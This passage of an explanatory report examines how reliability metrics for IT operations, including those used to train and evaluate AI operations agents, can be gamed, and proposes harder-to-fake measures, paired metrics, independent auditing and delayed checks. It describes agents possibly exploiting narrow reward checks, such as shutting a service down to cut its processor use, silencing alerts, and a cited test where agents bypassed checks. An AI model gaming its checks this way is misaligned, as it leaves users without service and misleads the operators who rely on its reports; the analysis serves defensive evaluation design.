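Researchers have begun to train operations agents in the same way. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-REME*, trained a small model to repair faults in demonstration applications, with this reward for each attempt:

$$R = 1 \cdot \text{success} + 0.1 \cdot \text{structure} + 0.1 \cdot \text{execution} + 0.5 \cdot \text{efficiency} - 2 \cdot \text{unsafe}$$

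The structure and execution terms reward a valid repair script that runs without errors. The efficiency term rewards short reasoning when the repair succeeds. If each term lies between 0 and 1, a successful but unsafe repair earns at most −0.3, less than a safe failure. The penalty is large enough to discourage unsafe repairs, provided the software detects that they are unsafe.

The efficiency term is riskier. Suppose a careful approach succeeds 90% of the time but earns no efficiency bonus, while a hasty one succeeds 65% of the time and earns the full bonus. Leaving out the two small terms, the average reward is 0.9 for the careful approach and 0.975 (0.65 × 1.5) for the hasty one, so training would favour the hasty one. There is no sign that this happened. On one application's hardest problems, the share repaired rose from 16% to 79%, and the average time fell from 343 seconds to 41.

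But the repair check is narrow. If the fault overloaded a service's processor, the check measures only that service's processor use. Shutting the service down would also reduce its processor use, while leaving users with no service, yet Zhang and colleagues consider the check perfectly accurate. The penalty for unsafe actions may prevent this particular trick. But the same benchmark supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so a high score can't rule out that the model learned to exploit the check.

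Zhang and colleagues also tried the agent on three production services, where engineers recorded 76% to 81% less time on repairs. This is useful evidence from outside the training environment, but it doesn't show whether the repairs lasted. After deployment, the model learns from engineers' corrections when its repairs fail. If its anomaly detector accepts a bad repair, engineers may never see the case, and the model won't learn from the mistake.

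Other projects guard against different problems. *AOI* (2026) describes a diagnosis agent whose training and test sets share no fault types, so it can't score well by memorising the answers. This separation wouldn't reveal a trick that works for any fault, such as restarting everything. *OpsLLM* (2026) trains a model to find root causes and uses a second, smaller model to score its reasoning. The developers built this scoring model from 1,615 injected faults kept separate from the reinforcement learning data. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that a small scoring model like this may become less reliable as training continues.

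Nobody seems to have measured this for operations agents by tracking the training score alongside an independent check of the service. The nearest evidence is probably from Arunkumar and colleagues, who also tested their trained models on 14 public access policies, some of them for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run their services. The model that had learned to pad its explanations still padded them in this test, although the problem wasn't visible in its overall score.

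## Choosing measures that are harder to game

Nobody has found a measure that can't be gamed, but some are much harder to fake than MTTR, which depends on tickets that the people under pressure often write. A company can instead use its records of users' requests, or have someone else measure recovery.

### Service lost to users

Suppose a company has two outages in a month. One cuts off every user for 10 minutes, and the other cuts off 1% of users for 120 minutes. The next month, the company has the same two outages, but an operations agent ends the smaller one in 20 minutes.

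| | Without the agent | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery time | 65 min | 15 min | −77% |
| Lost service (minutes × share of users) | 11.2 | 10.2 | −9% |

If the agent had halved the length of the complete outage instead, mean recovery time would have fallen by only 4%, but lost service would have fallen by 45%. A company that pays its engineers to lower mean recovery time is therefore paying them to work on the outage that causes less lost service.

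Lost service, the area of the dip in the resilience curve, is also hard to game with several common tricks. Splitting an outage into three incidents leaves the total unchanged, and logging hundreds of trivial incidents adds almost nothing to it. Declaring an incident late has no effect either if the company measures the loss from server logs instead of tickets.

The simplest version is the share of requests that fail, but *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) found that it can mislead. The most active 1% of users of one Google application made 62% of the requests, so the measure mostly reflects their experience. People also behave differently during an outage. If users make 1,000 requests an hour when a service works and 100 an hour when it doesn't, then over three hours up and three hours down, only about 9% of requests fail, although the service was down half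 the time.

Google's alternative, user-uptime, gives each user's time equal weight:

$$\text{user-uptime} = \frac{\sum_u \text{up}(u)}{\sum_u \left[\text{up}(u) + \text{down}(u)\right]}$$

User-uptime is the share of a user's active time that counts as uptime. The time from a successful request to the user's next request is uptime, $\text{up}(u)$, and the time from a failed request to the next one is downtime, $\text{down}(u)$. Suppose a user's requests succeed at 18:00, fail at 18:05 and 18:07, and succeed at 18:12 and 18:20. The user has 13 minutes of uptime and 7 of downtime, so user-uptime is 65%. Gaps longer than a cutoff (30 minutes for Gmail) count as neither. An agent that sent thousands of easy test requests from one account would raise the success rate but hardly change user-uptime.

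Google also calculates the worst availability in any minute, hour, day and so on, which makes it harder to hide a few bad hours in a good quarterly average. Two of its products, Drive and Hangouts, had the same availability over a month. Most of Hangouts' downtime came from one four-hour outage, while Drive had many short outages that were likely to continue until someone fixed the cause.

Some evidence suggests that the measure improved engineers' decisions. Drive's availability once dropped for about three weeks, apparently because of a single fault. When engineers plotted user-uptime and the success rate together, the lines diverged on day 18, and the team discovered that an attempted fix had introduced a second fault. Hauer and colleagues report that this sped up the repair, but they designed the measure and had no comparison group.

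User-uptime has loopholes too. If someone checks a broken service every 45 minutes, the measure counts no downtime for them, because the gaps between checks are longer than the cutoff. Server logs also omit requests that never reach the servers, as happened in the AWS outage of October 2025. The company must also decide which operations count. Google took a year to introduce the measure and spent most of it on that decision.

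### Paying for lost minutes

British electricity networks have earned or lost money on a similar measure since 2002. National Grid's *Key performance targets* defines this measure, customer minutes lost, as the average number of minutes that a customer goes without power. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Methodology Decision* (2020) values lost electricity at £21,000 per megawatt-hour, so an hour's outage in a home that would have used 0.4 kilowatt-hours counts as £8.40. Each company's target starts at the lower of a modelled figure and its own four-year average, which keeps customers from paying twice for the same improvement. The target then tightens by about 2% a year. A cap on rewards and penalties limits how much a company could gain by gaming the measure.

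Service improved. The average customer lost 88.94 minutes in 2001–02, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 October 2002 vol 391 c67W* (2002), and the Energy Networks Association put the average interruption at just over 30 minutes in 2019–20. But the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and no comparable networks went without the payments. Ofgem (2003) reported that minutes lost per customer had fallen by at least 30% since 1991–92, mostly before the payments began. The real fall was larger, because newer recording systems counted affected customers whom the old ones had missed. Better monitoring is likewise likely to make a company's service look worse at first.

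More recent results are mixed. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) shows that 10 of the 14 networks missed their target for minutes lost in 2024–25, and that the scheme cost the industry a net £50.9 million over two years. Because the targets keep tightening, a network can miss its target even if its service didn't get worse.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure that an SLO permits. An SLO of 99.9% over 30 days permits one request in 1,000 to fail, equivalent to 43.2 minutes of complete outage. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy from Google, requires a team to stop all releases except urgent and security fixes once it has overspent its budget for the past four weeks. The reasoning is that changes to the software cause roughly 70% of outages. The policy also requires a written review of any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

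The choice of window can determine whether that review happens. The online shop's outage used 8.6 outage-minutes, which is 21% of a four-week budget but 19.9% of a 30-day one.

Error budgets can also trigger alerts. The burn rate is the share of requests that fail divided by the share that the SLO permits. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly until the end of the period. The shop's rate during the outage was 20% / 0.1% = 200. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer in either of two situations:

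- The burn rate exceeds 14.4 over the past hour, which uses 2% of a 30-day budget.
- It exceeds 6 over the past six hours, which uses 5%.

The rate must also be above the limit over a window one-twelfth as long, so the alert stops soon after the problem does. With steady traffic, this rule would have paged the shop's engineer after 4.3 minutes. An operations agent that silenced the alert would gain little, because the failed requests would still use up the budget.

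A badly chosen alert rule can miss serious trouble. If a company's only alert triggers at a burn rate of 36 over an hour, a burn rate of 35 never triggers it but exhausts the month's error budget in 20.5 hours. Test traffic can also hide failures. Suppose a service gets 10 real requests an hour and its owners add 990 artificial ones. If every real request fails, the error rate is only 1% and the burn rate is 10. Google's recommended rule would take 3.6 hours to page anyone.

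The people who define the budget can also make it easier to meet:

| Choice | How to make the result look better |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Count error codes only, so that a wrong answer counts as a success |
| Threshold | Call a response slow after five seconds instead of one |
| Window | Lengthen it until good weeks outweigh a bad day |
| Exclusions | Blame another team, a supplier or the network |
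| Target | Lower it for the teams that miss it |

GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* shows how a company can make several of these changes for good reasons. GitLab, which hosts software projects, raised its threshold for slow responses to five seconds because the old one didn't suit every kind of request. It may adjust a team's result by hand after a system-wide incident. One group has a temporary target of 99.79% instead of 99.95%, which raises its budget from 20 minutes to 85. The availability formula combines errors with slow responses, so if 1% of requests fail and none are slow, availability is about 99.5%. GitLab publishes these rules and requires a written reason and senior approval for a relaxed target. A company that kept such changes private could report steady improvement even if its service stayed the same.

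Scott (2021), in *Avoiding the 'SLOs as Reliability Theater' trap*, warns that SLOs imposed from above can lead teams to check their graphs only before presenting them to leadership. He thinks SLOs work when the teams themselves find them useful. His advice is based on experience, and nobody seems to have compared similar teams with and without error budgets.

In Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021), Lorin Hochstein argues that error budgets reveal the causes of small, frequent incidents but not the risk of a huge one. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig, for example, had gone six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010. One study found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths, though this may be because careful airlines report more of their minor incidents. Hochstein gives no data on computer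 services, but a company still shouldn't treat an unspent error budget as evidence that a catastrophic outage is unlikely.

### Paired measures

A company can pair each headline number with another that gets worse if someone games it.

| Headline number | Partner | What the partner reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Share of incidents reopened within a week | Tickets closed too early |
| Recovery time | Number of incidents and total lost service | Split or trivial incidents |
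| Precision of warnings | Failures that came without a warning | A predictor that warns only when nearly certain |
| Share resolved without a person | Share of repairs that people later reverse | Wrong repairs |

Suppose an agent cuts recovery time from 30 minutes to 20, but the share of incidents reopened rises from 5% to 25%, and each reopened incident takes another hour. The average total recovery time per incident then rises from 33 minutes to 35.

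GitLab's *Incident Metrics* combines three targets. Median recovery time should be under 30 minutes, the share of serious incidents mitigated within 30 minutes should exceed 80%, and the number that take over an hour should approach zero. An agent that halved recovery time for only the shop's five shortest incidents would meet the first target, with a median of 29 minutes. But half the incidents would still take over 30 minutes, and three would take over an hour.

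Pairing two measures fails when both depend on the same unreliable record. GitLab measures time from when an incident is declared if nobody has entered when customers were first affected, so a blank field can improve all three results. A team can also keep its reopening rate low by opening a new ticket when the same fault returns. Ofgem faces a similar problem when customers lose power again after engineers restore it, and its *RIIO-ED1 regulatory instructions and guidance* (2020) requires companies to report those customers separately.

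### Measurement by someone with nothing to gain

The best evidence that independent measurement matters comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012). In the control group, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as usual. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements.

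Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. The crowding test for ambulance times looks for the same pattern. The new system made the reports more truthful, and the plants then reduced their pollution. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because Duflo and colleagues had a control group. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment alone would have been enough. Computer operations may also differ, since server logs are harder to fabricate than chimney readings.

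The vendor of an operations agent is in much the same position as the auditors whom the plants paid, especially if it charges for each resolved incident. The customer should count resolved incidents from its own logs, which the agent can't write to. At GitLab, one team owns the data behind the incident metrics and another owns the dashboard. This makes it harder to change the metrics unnoticed, though both teams work for the same company. Tian and colleagues score each benchmark run by applying fixed rules to a sealed recording, so an agent can't alter the evidence afterwards.

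### Late and unannounced checks

A repair that fails later is cheap to fake if nobody looks again. Suppose a bad repair breaks down at a random moment, after 12 hours on average. The chance of catching it depends on how long the company keeps watching:

| Time watched | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 8% |
| 24 hours | 86% |
| 1 week | Nearly 100% |

A full day also includes the busiest hour, when faults like the shop's appear. The company can record a provisional recovery time immediately and correct it if the repair fails.

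*Incident-Arena* shuts the agent down before running three minutes of test traffic, so the agent can't keep the service working by intervening during the test. The traffic begins at the start of the next traffic cycle, so the agent can't choose a quiet moment. The paper also cites a test of long coding tasks in which agents bypassed the check in 10.2% of attempts.

Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to bypass but can be unfair to the agent. It is better to state the rules and keep secret which repairs will be inspected. If an agent handles 100 incidents a month and 20 of its repairs are false, inspecting ten repairs at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false repair. The inspections will become less useful if developers train the agent on the results, so they should keep some checks out of training.

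### Incident reviews

Many resilience engineers would rather study incidents than count them. In an incident review, people reconstruct what happened from interviews, messages and logs, and ask why each decision made sense at the time. Nash (2023) argues in *Far from the Shallows* that these reviews are far more valuable than data on duration and severity.

Hochstein describes an incident in which his team deployed a possible fix and ran into another bug that had been in the code for ten days. A ticket might have recorded only "latent bug". Months later, Hochstein drew a timeline and saw that the test version of the software had been in good condition only over a weekend, when the team doesn't normally deploy, so nobody had released the code and the bug had stayed hidden. MTTR could not have revealed this problem with the release process.

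Incident reviews can also be done for show. On Google's reliability podcast, John Allspaw said that companies often allow the least time to explain the most serious incidents, and that people fill in templates instead of investigating. He also said that engineers may avoid declaring an incident because of the paperwork or the attention, in which case it doesn't get reviewed.

Managers' main objection to written reviews is that they don't show whether things are improving. Huerta Granda, in *The metrics question*, says that leaders keep asking for the usual numbers and recommends presenting those numbers with context. De Vesine and Luck (2025), in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, warn that MTTR and raw incident counts create perverse incentives.

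Practitioners have proposed several replacements. On the same podcast, Casey Rosenthal suggested asking participants whether they learned anything from a review, then their managers whether it helped the team, and finally executives whether it affected the business. *Mean Time to WTF* (Forsgren, 2026) recommends measuring the friction engineers experience when they run a service. *Going beyond MTTx and measuring “good” incident management* (Evans, 2025) prefers the time until someone starts work, the time until the incident has a leader, the frequency of updates and the number of pages outside working hours.

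These recommendations come without evidence that adopting them improved a service. Evans's company, which sells incident-management software, based its measures on more than 100,000 incidents, but that shows only that it can calculate them. An operations agent could also easily game some of the measures, since it can start work within a second and post an update every minute without understanding the problem.

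Managers can use both numbers and reviews. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a case study from Microsoft's Azure, reports that incident data helped drive improvements, though this is the team's own account. A company could track lost service to see the trend and use reviews to decide what to fix. It should review the most damaging incidents, some near misses and a few incidents chosen at random, because teams that choose their own cases may leave out the embarrassing ones.

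### What to ask for

A buyer or manager can ask for different evidence depending on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "We recover faster" | The same start and end points throughout, results by incident type, and enough incidents to give a narrow confidence interval |
| "Customers lose less service" | Lost service from request logs and outside probes, with the same exclusions in both periods |
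| "We met our SLO" | The written definition, dated changes to it, and results with and without exclusions |
| "Our agent repairs 80% of faults" | A count that includes abandoned cases, with rechecks by someone other than the vendor after a restart and a full day of traffic |
| "Our predictor is 90% precise" | A test on later data, the number of missed failures and, once people act on warnings, a random holdout |
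| "The agent saves 1,000 hours a month" | Total staff hours, including checking and maintenance, in randomly chosen weeks with and without the agent |
| "A major outage is now less likely" | Reviews of near misses and realistic drills, since a good record on small incidents is weak evidence |
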